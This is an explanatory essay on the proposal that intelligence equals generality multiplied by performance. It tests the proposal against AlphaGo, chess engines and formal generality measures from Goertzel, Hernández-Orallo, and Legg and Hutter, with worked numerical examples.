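# Intelligence as generality times performance, and whether narrow systems are intelligent

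## The proposal to multiply generality by performance

The product definition defines intelligence as generality multiplied by performance. Generality is how wide a range of tasks a system can handle, and performance is how well it does them. The definition is a minor, recent proposal in a long debate among psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists about what intelligence is. It comes up mostly in discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), where engineers have built programs that outdo every human at one activity and can do nothing else. Its main attraction is that it would explain why such programs often do not seem intelligent.

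The usual example is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one, and a later version beat the world champion. In *AlphaGo*, its history of the project, Google DeepMind describes the program as arguably the strongest Go player ever. One neural network picks out likely moves, another predicts the winner, and a search procedure looks ahead. All three parts deal only with positions on a Go board.

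*General intelligence*, an article on the AI-safety reference site Arbital, illustrates the limit with the example of a player who telephones Lee in the middle of the night so that he will play worse the next day. Doing this would help AlphaGo win, but the program could never try it because it plans only among legal Go moves and cannot learn about telephones, sleep or people.

People can disagree about whether AlphaGo is more intelligent than a person, less intelligent, or not intelligent at all. Someone who thinks of intelligence as skill at hard problems will lean towards "more". Someone who thinks of everything a person does in an ordinary day will lean towards "less". Someone who sees AlphaGo as an instrument, like a very good pocket calculator, will doubt that the word applies. The same person can be drawn to more than one of these answers. Lee had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that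 calculated probabilities, but after seeing it make a move that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played, he concluded, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

The puzzle still arises for AI systems developed since AlphaGo. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) describes AI as combining superhuman capacities in some domains with subhuman ones in others, and argues against ranking intelligence on a single scale. The product definition, by contrast, keeps the single scale and gives a rule for placing an uneven system on it.

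### Performance, generality, domains and narrow systems

Performance is easier to picture than generality. AlphaGo improved by playing thousands of games against different versions of itself. The version that beat Lee played better than an early version, but both played the same game and had the same options, so they differed only in performance.

AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero differ in generality. In the retrospective *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026), Google DeepMind's chief executive, recounts that AlphaZero started with only the rules and could master any two-player game in which both sides see the whole position, including Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess). AlphaZero is therefore more general than AlphaGo, but still far less general than a person. However, AlphaZero learned each game separately, so the learning method is broader than any one of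 the players it produces. "Can handle" might mean "can do now" or "can learn to do", and a system may look narrow in one sense and fairly broad in the other. *General intelligence* uses the second meaning, and describes an artificial general intelligence as one that could learn domains it had no knowledge of when it was first switched on.

A domain is a group of related tasks that count as one kind. Arbital's *Cognitive domain* gives the example of a robotic car, whose domain is driving legally and safely in a city. The component that plots the car's route might have a much more abstract domain, finding efficient paths through a network. Domains nest inside each other, so anyone counting the domains a system covers has to decide which layer to count.

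The outermost layer is what Arbital's *Real-world domain* describes as the superdomain that contains all of reality. Here a chess player might win by making funny faces at the opponent, and a robotic driver might start a hedge fund and use the profits to hire a human driver. An ordinary robotic car has realistic surroundings, including rain, deer and burst tyres, but it responds to all of them by steering, accelerating and braking. Generality in this sense depends less on how many separate skills a system has than on how many kinds of means it can use to reach a single goal.

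A narrow system performs well in one domain or a few and cannot act outside them. Chess engines and AlphaGo are examples. A narrow system can still be useful and do difficult work. AlphaFold, another Google DeepMind program, has predicted the three-dimensional structures of all 200 million proteins known to science. More than three million researchers use the results, and Hassabis and a colleague won a Nobel Prize for the work. Hassabis nonetheless calls the company's scientific models "highly specialized" and thinks that fundamental breakthroughs will need general systems that find connections between subjects.

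*General intelligence* advises against using "artificial general intelligence" and "human-level AI" as synonyms, because a mind could perhaps be weaker than a human one and still be highly general. Generality and performance are easy to confuse with human-level ability because humans are the one familiar case of a mind that is very broad and also performs well.

### Where the formula comes from

The explicit formula appears in *Are Intelligence and Generality Orthogonal?*, a short post that a writer called cubefox published on 18 July 2022 on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. The post starts from what cubefox considers a common assumption, that intelligent systems vary along two axes, from low to high intelligence and from narrow to general. On this view, AlphaGo is fairly intelligent but quite narrow, while humans are quite intelligent and quite general. At this stage, cubefox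 uses "intelligence" to mean roughly performance, or how well a system does the things it does.

That is an odd way to use the word if narrow systems do not seem intelligent, and the formula is a response to the oddity. cubefox reports a suggestion from Matthew Barnett, who writes on AI forecasting, that what people commonly mean by "intelligence" is really a multiplicative combination of the two axes:

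Intelligence2 = Generality × Intelligence1

Intelligence1 is performance, and Intelligence2 is intelligence in what Barnett takes to be the everyday sense. The subscripts distinguish the two because the word "intelligence" appears on both sides of the equation.

The post is a thin source for a definition. cubefox reports Barnett's suggestion second-hand and spends only a few sentences on it before returning to the question in the title. The post gives no units for either factor and no data on how people talk. cubefox does not insist on the formula, and remarks that there seems to be some notion of intelligence separate from generality, whatever anyone calls it. The idea deserves attention because it states in one line something that many people seem to half believe about chess programs, and a claim that short is easy to test.

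The proposal concerns the ordinary meaning of the word "intelligence", so it could be wrong about usage and still be a useful way to score machines. According to cubefox, people would not intuitively call something intelligent unless it had enough of both generality and performance. This counts against a brilliant specialist, and also against a creature that handles a great many situations badly (the post's example is insects). cubefox hedges the point about specialists, writing that a very narrow AI "perhaps" does not seem intelligent, even when it is very good at its one task.

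Some invented numbers show how the formula would settle the puzzle about AlphaGo. Suppose generality is the number of domains a system can handle, and performance is its average score in those domains, from 0 to 100. AlphaGo handles one domain and scores 100, so its product is 100. A person who handles fifty domains with an average score of 20 gets 1,000. By this measure, the person is ten times as intelligent as AlphaGo, even though AlphaGo's average score is five times as high.

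But AlphaGo's product is not zero, so multiplication alone supports calling it less intelligent than a person, but not calling it unintelligent. That conclusion also requires a cut-off, a score below which people don't call a system intelligent. cubefox's phrase about a sufficient amount of both suggests a separate minimum for each factor instead. A system that scores very high on one factor and very low on the other could pass a cut-off on the product and still miss one of the minimums. The post treats the verbal gloss and the equation as the same idea, although they are not quite the same.

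### An older version of the two factors

Psychologists had distinguished similar quantities about a century earlier. Thorndike, Bregman and colleagues separated the level, range and speed of an intellect in *The Measurement of Intelligence*, a report on their research at Columbia University's Teachers College between 1922 and 1925. Level is the difficulty of the hardest tasks a person can do. Range is how many of the tasks at a given difficulty the person can do, where two tasks are equally difficult if the same percentage of some chosen group succeeds at each. Speed is the time a task takes. Level plays a similar part to performance, but is not quite the same because it ignores how well the person does on other tasks.

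Thorndike and colleagues held that each of the three was essential. An intellect with zero range at every level could do nothing, however high its potential level. Multiplication has the same property, because anything times zero is zero. But they stopped well short of multiplying. If one person can do everything another can and one more task of the same difficulty, they were willing to call that person's intellect better or more useful. They doubted whether anyone could rightly call it greater, because this would assume that people can weigh range against level on a common scale. The product definition depends on that assumption, which they left as an open question.

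They also thought that level mattered far more than range to intelligence in the ordinary sense. Suppose a job requires 144 tasks of a certain difficulty, and the best available person can do 72 of them. An employer can hire a second person to do another 45 and a third to do the last 27. But if nobody available can do tasks that hard, hiring more people won't help. They added that, by common sense, Louis Pasteur ranks far above the most widely competent family doctor.

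On that view AlphaGo rates much higher than under the product definition, because it supplies a rare skill and the abilities it lacks are easy to get elsewhere. Hassabis predicts an arrangement of this kind, in which general AI systems call on specialised tools, such as AlphaFold for protein structures. But the hiring argument is about scarcity, and something can be scarce and valuable without being what people mean by "intelligent". Thorndike and colleagues also did not have anything like AlphaGo in mind. Among the people they tested, level and range went together, so either was a fair sign of the other, and how the two were combined seldom made much practical difference. For a program with an extraordinary level in one game and no range beyond it, whether it counts as intelligent depends on how level and range are combined.

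### What is at issue

The formula is well defined only if we can specify what counts as a domain and put performance in different domains, such as Go and cooking, on scales that make an average meaningful. If another equally reasonable way of dividing up the domains would reverse the ranking of AlphaGo and a person, the formula does not establish which is more intelligent.

Even a precise formula could fail to match how people use the word "intelligent". Whether this one does is an empirical question, and intuitions about a single program will not settle it. Lee's remark about creativity is a small piece of evidence that people sometimes credit narrow systems with mental qualities, but "creative" does not mean "intelligent", and Lee was speaking as an opponent in the middle of a famous match.

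If one adopts the formula anyway, as a stipulation, any claim about intelligence becomes a claim about the product of generality and performance, and its truth value may change. This matters most for two claims that are both called "orthogonality". The name comes from the geometrical term for lines at right angles, because moving along one of two perpendicular axes leaves one's position on the other unchanged.

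Generality-performance independence is the claim that any degree of generality can go with any level of performance. It is the claim in the title of cubefox's post and concerns only what a system can do.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the orthogonality thesis in a 2012 paper. It is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The EA Forum's *Orthogonality thesis* describes ability and motivation as independent of each other.

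## What generality is and how it can be measured

The product definition needs a number for generality. In the invented figures for AlphaGo and a person, that number was a count of domains, although people disagree about what to count. Researchers have proposed more careful methods, and a chess engine is a good test case for them. An engine picks strong moves in any legal chess position and does nothing else, so a measure that fits the ordinary idea of generality should rank it at or near the bottom.

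### Counting domains

The simplest way to measure generality is to list domains and count how many a system can handle. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for describing AI systems, includes a five-level scale of this kind from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel. A level 1 agent can master a single task, such as one game, but cannot transfer the skill even to closely related domains. A level 3 agent can work in several domains that call on different abilities, such as language and logic. Level 4 covers most of the domains of human thought, and level 5 covers all of them. The scale correctly places a chess engine at level 1. But the levels only rank systems. The scale doesn't define level 4 as twice as general as level 2, so it makes little sense to multiply a level by a performance score.

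Generality is easier to multiply by performance when it is measured as a share of a fixed list of abilities. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) divide the abilities of a well-educated adult into ten components, each worth 10% of the total score. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. The components come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from test results. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) uses only five domains from the same theory, gives a system 0, 0.5 or 1 in each, and combines the results into a generality score between 0 and 1.

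These totals mix breadth with skill. A system could reach 50% in *A Definition of AGI* with full marks on five components or half marks on all ten. The more mathematical definitions also mix the two. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, define generality as a model's expected performance over a set of tasks, where each task has a probability. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, does much the same, and adds a budget for computing power, memory and other resources. An expected performance of 0.1 could mean a system does a tenth of the tasks perfectly or all of them badly. The product definition already has a factor for performance, so using this average as the generality factor would count performance twice.

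Choosing a pass mark removes most of the overlap. Generality is then the total weight of the tasks on which the system reaches the mark:

Generality = total weight of the tasks with performance ≥ θ

Here θ (theta) is the pass mark, and the task weights add up to 1. Majumdar uses a threshold like this to turn scores into successes and failures. With fifty domains of equal weight, a chess engine gets 1/50, or 0.02. If every task is a chess position, it gets 1.

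Generality also depends on the pass mark, θ. Someone who learned the rules of chess yesterday counts as able to play it if θ is low but not if θ is high, so changing θ changes where generality ends and performance begins.

### Goertzel's intellectual breadth

Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", instead measures generality by how evenly an agent's competence is spread across different situations. He introduced this measure in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010) as a "degree of generality", meant to distinguish general AI from narrow AI rigorously. In a review of his work, *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), he calls it intellectual breadth.

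His unit is a context, which combines an environment, a goal and a stretch of time. For each context, one takes how well the agent achieves the goal relative to the computing resources it uses, and multiplies this by weights for the environment and the goal. Dividing each result by the total gives a set of shares, p₁, p₂ and so on, that add up to 1. Breadth is the entropy of these shares, a standard measure of how even a distribution is:

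Breadth = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

If an agent is equally competent in n contexts of equal weight, every share is 1/n, and the formula simplifies:

Breadth = −n × (1/n) × log(1/n) = log n

With logarithms to base 2, eight contexts give 3 bits, two give 1 bit, and one gives zero. So if chess counts as one context, a chess engine has zero breadth, and the product of its breadth and performance is zero however well it plays. That would support calling the engine unintelligent without a cut-off, whereas the simple count of domains would need one.

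Breadth also measures generality separately from performance. An agent that is mediocre in eight contexts and an agent that is superb in the same eight both have a breadth of 3 bits, because dividing by the total removes the overall level of performance. For this reason Goertzel calls breadth "largely orthogonal" to an agent's degree of capability.

But because of the division, an agent's breadth can fall when it improves. An agent with a competence of 0.1 in each of two contexts has a breadth of 1 bit. If it improves to 0.9 in one context and stays the same in the other, its shares become 0.9 and 0.1, and its breadth drops to about 0.47 bits, even though it has lost no ability. Entropy measures how evenly an agent's competence is spread across contexts, but an agent with uneven competence can still handle a wide range of them.

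### Success up to a level of difficulty

In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) start from the fact that no agent with limited resources can do everything. They argue that an agent is fully general if it can do all tasks up to some level of difficulty, and less general if it fails at some easy tasks while succeeding at harder ones.

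To turn this into a number, they place every task on a scale of difficulty, h, and let ψ(h) be the agent's average success on tasks of that difficulty, from 0 to 1. Plotting ψ against h gives a curve, and the agent's capability, Ψ, is the area under it:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

The next quantity is H, the average difficulty of the tasks the agent solves:

H = (1/Ψ) ∫ h ψ(h) dh

For an agent that solves everything up to difficulty Ψ and nothing beyond, the successes lie evenly between 0 and Ψ, so H is exactly half of Ψ. If the agent misses some easy tasks and makes up for them with harder ones, H is greater than that. The spread, S, measures the excess, and generality is its reciprocal:

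S = √(Ψ(2H − Ψ))

Generality = 1/S

An agent that solves every task up to difficulty 4 and nothing harder has a rectangular curve 4 wide and 1 high, so Ψ = 4. The average difficulty of its successes, H, is 2, so S = √(4 × (4 − 4)) = 0 and its generality is infinite. A second agent solves half of the tasks at every difficulty from 0 to 8. Its curve is 8 wide and 0.5 high, so Ψ is again 4, but H is 4, so S = √(4 × (8 − 4)) = 4 and its generality is 0.25. The table adds an agent that solves only the harder half of the range.

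| What the agent solves | Capability Ψ | Mean difficulty H | Spread S | Generality 1/S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything from 0 to 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | infinite |
| Half of the tasks from 0 to 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Everything from 4 to 8, nothing easier | 4 | 6 | 5.66 | 0.18 |

A chess engine can look rather like the perverse-sounding agent in the last row. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues allow difficulty to be defined either by the task itself, such as the memory it demands, or by how many members of some population succeed at it. A chess engine can beat a grandmaster but can't recognise a friend's face, although a scale built from human results would rate the first task extremely hard and the second trivial.

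Suppose instead that difficulty comes from the tasks themselves, that chess makes up 2% of the tasks at every level, and that the engine solves every chess task up to difficulty 100. Then Ψ is 2, H is 50 and S is 14, so the engine's generality is about 0.07. The engine is very narrow compared with a perfectly general agent of the same capability, which would solve every task up to difficulty 2.

The measure is less reliable for comparing agents of different capability. If the engine improves until it solves chess tasks up to difficulty 200, its spread doubles to 28 and its generality halves. If chess makes up half of the list instead of 2%, the original engine's spread rises to 50 and its generality falls to 0.02, even though it now covers far more of the list. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also offer a normalised version that runs from −1 to +1, but it is zero for any agent whose success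 rate doesn't depend on difficulty, whether the agent solves 2% of the tasks or half of them. So the measure captures how reliably an agent does easy tasks before hard ones, not how wide a range of tasks it covers.

Infinite generality also causes a problem when generality is multiplied by capability. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues ask whether we can conceive of a general system that is not very intelligent, such as an assistant that can do only a wide range of simple things. Their measure allows for one, since an agent that solves everything up to difficulty 1 is as general as an agent that solves everything up to difficulty 100. But both agents have infinite generality, so the product is infinite for both, despite their different capabilities.

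Another problem is that stretching the difficulty scale changes the area under the curve. Hernández-Orallo (2018) points this out in *I.G.*, an early version of the proposal. The two agents in the worked example both have a capability of 4. If we square every difficulty, the agent that solves everything now does so up to 16 and has a capability of 16, while the agent that solves half now does so up to 64 and has a capability of 32. If we take square roots instead, the first agent is ahead, with 2 against about 1.4, even though neither agent has changed. Hernández-Orallo replies that some scales make more sense than others, especially if difficulty has a unit that can be added up, like an amount of computation. Stretching never affects perfect generality, because a curve that drops from 1 to 0 in a single step still does so afterwards.

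Small changes to the formula can undo its purpose. Dhar and colleagues adopt the same approach in the paper that also defines generality as an average. They have good reason to, since an average cannot distinguish a system that fails only at trivial tasks from one that fails only at the hardest. But they compute spread as the scatter of an agent's successes around their mean difficulty, which is not zero even when the agent solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it. Their formula gives a spread of about 6.5 to an agent that solves every task from difficulty 0 to 8, and about 4.6 to an agent that solves half of those tasks, so the agent that solves them all is rated less general. The 2021 formula gives spreads of 0 and 4, which ranks the two agents correctly.

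### Learning new tasks

The methods described so far treat a system's abilities as fixed. Many people think generality depends more on what a system could learn. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, an essay on the website If Anyone Builds It, illustrates the difference with two people new to a town. Alice memorises the routes to the hardware store, the grocery store and the office, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on the routes she knows, but Beth can find addresses she has never visited. A test that covered only their usual errands would not measure that ability.

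On this view, Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, has almost no generality, because it could not even learn checkers. AlphaGo's successors are harder to classify, because a trained chess system is as narrow as Deep Blue, but the algorithm that trained it is more general. The If Anyone Builds It essay notes that one such algorithm could also play Atari video games.

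Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, sort definitions of artificial general intelligence by whether they require a system to do tasks straight away or to learn them, and by scope: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. They favour learning, and would measure it by how fast an agent acquires new skills. (The AI researcher François Chollet likewise defines intelligence by efficiency in acquiring skills.) They argue that nobody could test every skill, because the list is endless, but that speed of learning can be measured. This argument seems incomplete, because an agent may learn languages fast and juggling slowly, so a single figure for its speed still requires someone to choose the tasks and average over them.

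Hernández-Orallo and colleagues distinguish "potential" from "actual" generality and say that their formulas apply to both, although their experiments on people, animals and AI systems cover only actual generality. The other measures can also be applied to both. Let f(t, N) be a system's performance on task t after N rounds of practice. Performance at N = 0 shows what the system can do now, and performance at a large N shows what it can learn. For any N, one can count the tasks on which the system passes the mark, compute the entropy, or plot the curve as before. Majumdar says that a claim about general intelligence must specify, among other things, how much practice the system is allowed.

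The size of the practice allowance, N, can make a large difference. A newborn baby can do almost nothing, but with twenty years of practice it can do most of what adults do. A chess engine without a learning procedure scores the same at every N. So the baby is less general than the engine when N is small and far more general when N is large.

### How to divide up the tasks

All of these measures depend on a list of tasks that someone chose, and how those tasks are grouped can change the result. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe two agents, a and b, that each get 62.5% of 24 questions right. With the questions in six groups of four, a scores something in every group, while b fails two groups completely, so a looks more general. But if we sort the same answers into four domains, we find that a got every question in one domain wrong. And if we arrange them by difficulty, b does consistently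 well on the easy questions and its score drops sharply on the hard ones, while a is erratic throughout.

Choosing domains from an established theory narrows the options but still allows different lists. *A Definition of AGI* and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* both draw on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, but the first lists ten domains and the second lists five. A system that had mastered exactly one domain and could do nothing else would score 10% on the list of ten. On the list of five, averaging the scores would give it 20%, or 0% if the list left out its one domain.

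Entropy is particularly sensitive to how domains are divided. Suppose a list contains 49 everyday domains and chess, and someone splits chess into 1,024 contexts, one for each combination of opponent and time limit. An engine that only plays chess, and does equally well in all these contexts, goes from a breadth of zero to log 1,024, or 10 bits, without any change in its abilities. A person who handles the 49 everyday domains equally well but has never learned chess has a breadth of only log 49, about 5.6 bits. Giving each chess context a tiny weight does not help, because the engine's shares must still add up to 1, so each is still 1/1,024.

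The weighted share works better here because splitting a domain doesn't change it, as long as the domain's total weight stays the same. If the 1,024 chess contexts together have the weight that chess had before, the engine still gets 0.02. But somebody has to decide how much weight chess deserves, and the obvious neutral answer doesn't work.

### Why every possible task cannot count equally

Generality can't be measured by including every possible task and weighting them all equally, though that would be the neutral choice. This follows from the no-free-lunch theorems, which began with work by David Wolpert. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) gives the basic result that if all problems of inferring a pattern from data are equally likely, all methods of inference perform equally well.

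If all possible sequences count equally, a person, a chimpanzee and a tossed coin are equally good at prediction. Suppose the task is to predict the third digit of a sequence of 0s and 1s from the first two. There are eight possible sequences. After 1, 1, the next digit is 1 in one sequence and 0 in another, and the same holds for every other opening. A predictor that always repeats the last digit is right in four of the eight sequences. So is one that always picks the opposite digit, and a person who thinks hard can do no better. Longer sequences don't change this, because for every sequence that continues a pattern, another breaks it at the next step.

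*Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) gives another version of the theorem, for tasks that involve sorting things into two classes. It states that for every learner there is some task at which it fails and another learner succeeds. The paper also notes that, given any machine for extrapolating patterns, one can build another that handles all the same patterns and one more. This means there is no most general learner, just as there is no largest number, but some learners can still be more general than others.

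The usual reply is that tasks don't all deserve equal weight. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that our world is highly structured, so a learner that expects simple patterns will do well in it, and that a theorem which makes general learning look futile contradicts our experience. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter build this preference for simplicity into their definition of intelligence. They weight each environment by the length of the shortest computer program that can generate it, halving the weight for every extra binary digit. Goertzel lets evaluators choose the weights to suit the environments and goals they have in mind.

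Weighting tasks by simplicity is principled, but the weights may not match what people care about. The rules of chess fit into a short program, so chess might get far more weight than cooking dinner in an unfamiliar kitchen.

Majumdar concludes that generality always depends on a choice of tasks and weights, and that claims about general intelligence that don't specify this choice are undefined rather than false. He also proves that arbitrarily small changes to the weights can make a system lose the status of a general intelligence. This is a bigger problem for a yes-or-no label than for a score. Moving 1% of the weight from tasks a system passes to tasks it fails lowers the weighted share of tasks it passes by 0.01, which changes the label only if that share was within 0.01 of the threshold.

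### The dispute between LeCun and Hassabis

Two well-known AI researchers argued publicly about generality in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that people's sense of themselves as general is an illusion. He gave chess as an example of how specialised humans are, saying that the brain doesn't have enough memory to search through the possible lines of play.

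Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree, as the no-free-lunch theorems imply. But he described brains as approximate Turing machines (a Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory). He said such a system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. On chess, he found it amazing that humans had invented the game at all.

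LeCun, Goldfeder and two others wrote *AI Must Embrace Specialization*, which answers Hassabis directly. They doubt that brains are approximate Turing machines, but say this would not matter even if it were true. Because their memory, time and attention are limited, people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, and they cannot perceive the rest. Even Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards.

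Neither side's standard helps to compare a person with a chess engine. Hassabis's test does not separate brains from laptops, because a laptop with unlimited time and memory can also compute anything computable. If the standard is instead the share of all possible problems that a system can handle, people, chimpanzees and chess engines are all so close to zero that the differences between them are negligible. The point about Carlsen is mainly about performance, since he can play chess but an engine plays it better. His losses count against human generality only if "handling" chess means playing as well as the best engines, and by that standard no human can handle chess.

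*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a 2014 LessWrong post, made an argument like LeCun's before this dispute began. It says that humans are "very far from being general intelligences" because they would be hopeless at predicting what a complicated, randomly chosen Turing machine would do. One commenter replied that nothing with limited computing power could do that, and that humans have specialised in hundreds or thousands of domains, such as chemical engineering and programming. This reply seems right, because a test that everyone fails cannot show who is more general.

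The difference between humans and other animals is still large. Humans learn to write software and design aircraft, while chimpanzees, our closest living relatives, do not. The If Anyone Builds It essay adds that people have flown faster than a peregrine falcon and dived deeper than a sperm whale in machines they designed, although nothing in their evolution prepared them for either. Goldfeder and colleagues grant that humans are remarkably adaptable within the range of tasks they evolved to address, but a range that includes aircraft design is hard to describe as narrow. Humans are more general than chimpanzees on almost any list of things to learn, unless the list consists mostly of tasks that suit chimpanzees, such as climbing trees.

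This shows who is more general but not by how much, and the product definition requires the ratio. According to the essay, nobody yet has a mature formal theory of generality. In the invented example, AlphaGo's performance was five times the person's, so the person ranks as more intelligent only if they are more than five times as general. If Go carries more than a fifth of the total weight, even a person who can handle everything on the list is less than five times as general, so AlphaGo ranks higher.

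## What multiplying the two factors implies

Three systems and ten tasks, each scored from 0 to 1, are enough to test the product definition. A score of 0 means that the system cannot do the task at all. A chess engine scores 1 on chess and 0 on the other nine tasks. An insect-like agent scores 0.1 on all ten, and a person scores 0.7 on all ten. If the definition captures the intuition, the person should count as intelligent and the other two should not, because the engine is too narrow and the insect-like agent does everything badly.

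### The product equals the average

Let generality be the share of tasks on which a system scores above 0, and let performance be its mean score on those tasks. The engine scores above 0 on a tenth of the tasks, with a mean of 1, so its product is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. The insect-like agent scores above 0 on every task, with a mean of 0.1, so its product is also 0.1. The person scores above 0 on every task with a mean of 0.7, which gives 1 × 0.7 = 0.7.

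That looks like a success for the definition, since the person is far ahead. But adding up each system's ten scores and dividing by ten gives the same three numbers. This always happens. Suppose a system covers k of n tasks and its scores add up to T. Then:

Generality × performance = (k/n) × (T/k) = T/n

The number of tasks covered, k, cancels out, leaving the ordinary average over all n tasks. The same cancellation occurs if some tasks carry more weight than others, as long as both factors use the same weights. In the earlier figures for AlphaGo and a person, generality was a count instead of a share, so the product was each one's total points.

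So this version of the product penalises narrowness exactly as much as an average does. In an average, strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another, and the engine's perfect chess makes up for nine failures, so it matches an agent that can do a little of everything. Breadth raises the product only through the points it adds. If the engine learned draughts and scored 0.2, its generality would double to 0.2, its performance would fall to 0.6, and its product would rise from 0.1 to 0.12. The gain of 0.02 is the 0.2 points for draughts divided by ten.

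Anything times zero is zero, but this never makes multiplication stricter than averaging here, because no system has a zero for only one factor. A system that can do anything at all has some generality and some performance, and a system that can do nothing has neither.

Raising the pass mark doesn't help much, because it breaks the tie in the specialist's favor. If a task counts as covered only when the score is at least 0.5, the insect-like agent covers no tasks and drops to 0, while the engine stays at 0.1.

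Squaring generality would penalise narrowness more heavily, giving the engine 0.01 and leaving the other two scores unchanged. Someone might do this by accident by multiplying the average performance over all ten tasks by the share of tasks covered, because that average already includes the share. The equation in the original LessWrong post doesn't square generality, and the post gives no reason to do so.

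### Removing the ceiling on performance

The person beats the engine partly because no performance score can exceed 1, so a system that covers a tenth of the tasks can never get more than 0.1 overall, however good it is at them.

Suppose instead that a score of 1 means human expert performance and that scores can go higher. If the engine scores 10 on chess, its product is 0.1 × 10 = 1.0, which is higher than the person's 0.7. A chess score of 7 would make the two products equal. The average score over the ten tasks changes in the same way, because it still equals the product.

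Some tests have a natural maximum score, such as getting every question right. The right maximum for chess is less obvious. The share of games won against the human world champion cannot exceed 1, but two engines that win every such game would get the same score even if one always beat the other. A rating scale would have to extend above the human level to distinguish them.

Researchers who want to track progress in AI have good reason to prefer scales with no upper limit. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates tasks and systems on 18 such scales, each starting at 0, so that they can still measure systems as they improve. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) likewise assigns language models an ability from zero to infinity. If the product uses such a scale, performance can grow without limit,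 while the share of tasks covered cannot exceed 1. A sufficiently good specialist will then score higher than any generalist whose own performance stays the same.

### Measuring breadth by entropy

With Goertzel's entropy measure of breadth as the generality factor, the engine finally scores 0, as the intuition requires, because a system with a single task has a breadth of 0. The other two systems spread their competence evenly over ten tasks, so each has a breadth of log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. The table compares this measure with the share of tasks covered. Its last column gives the effective number of tasks, which is 2 raised to the power of the entropy.

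| System | Share × mean score | Bits × mean score | Effective number × mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine, scoring 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Chess engine, scoring 10 | 1.0 | 0 | 10 |
| Insect-like agent | 0.1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Person | 0.7 | 2.33 | 7 |

When breadth is measured in bits, the engine scores exactly 0, with or without a ceiling. The effective number of tasks can be calculated from the bits, and vice versa. Yet in the last column, the engine again ties with the insect-like agent, and the engine that scores 10 again ranks ahead of the person. All three columns multiply breadth by performance, so whether the product matches the intuition about narrow systems depends on the scale and the measure of breadth.

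Giving every single-task system a zero also has a drawback, because the score ignores how well each one performs. The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol gets the same score as the early version that played badly and a program that can only play noughts and crosses.

Entropy does handle near-specialists well. If the engine scores 0.01 on a second task, its breadth becomes 0.08 bits, its mean score about 0.5 and their product 0.04. If its chess score then rises from 1 to 10, the product only reaches about 0.06, because the extra skill at chess makes its scores even more uneven. From there, each doubling of the chess score adds about 0.005. The engine would have to double its chess score about 55 times to match the insect-like agent.

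But all this assumes that chess counts as one task. Splitting it into 1,024 contexts, as in the earlier example, would give the engine a product of 10 and the person about 7.

### Measuring generality by spread

The other candidate for the generality factor was 1/S, where S is the spread. With this factor, the product is infinite for any agent that never fails below its limit of difficulty, even one that can only add single digits. A person who occasionally fails an easy task has a finite product and ranks below that agent.

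Excluding perfect agents would not solve the problem. Suppose an agent solves a fraction c of the tasks at every difficulty up to q, and nothing harder. Its capability, Ψ, is cq, and its spread works out as q√(c(1 − c)). If capability serves as the performance factor, then:

Ψ × 1/S = cq / (q√(c(1 − c))) = √(c/(1 − c))

The product does not depend on the difficulty limit, q. Capability and spread are both in units of difficulty, so dividing one by the other leaves a pure number that describes only the shape of the agent's success curve. An agent that solves 99% of tasks up to difficulty 1 therefore scores about 9.9, while one that solves 90% of tasks up to difficulty 100 scores 3, even though it can do far more.

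The normalised version of the measure causes a different problem. It gives negative generality to an agent that fails easy tasks and solves hard ones, so the product of the two factors can fall further below zero the more capable the agent is.

1/S is unsuitable as a factor in this product, but that doesn't make it a bad way to describe generality separately from capability, which was its purpose.

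### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

One well-known formal definition of machine intelligence combines breadth and performance by adding. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula for it is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The symbols mean the following:

- π (pi) is the agent. It can be any rule for choosing the next action, given everything that has happened so far.
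- μ (mu) is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins, the agent guesses how many heads will come up, and a correct guess earns a reward.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. The definition admits only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.
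- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment: the length, in binary digits, of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen reference computer.
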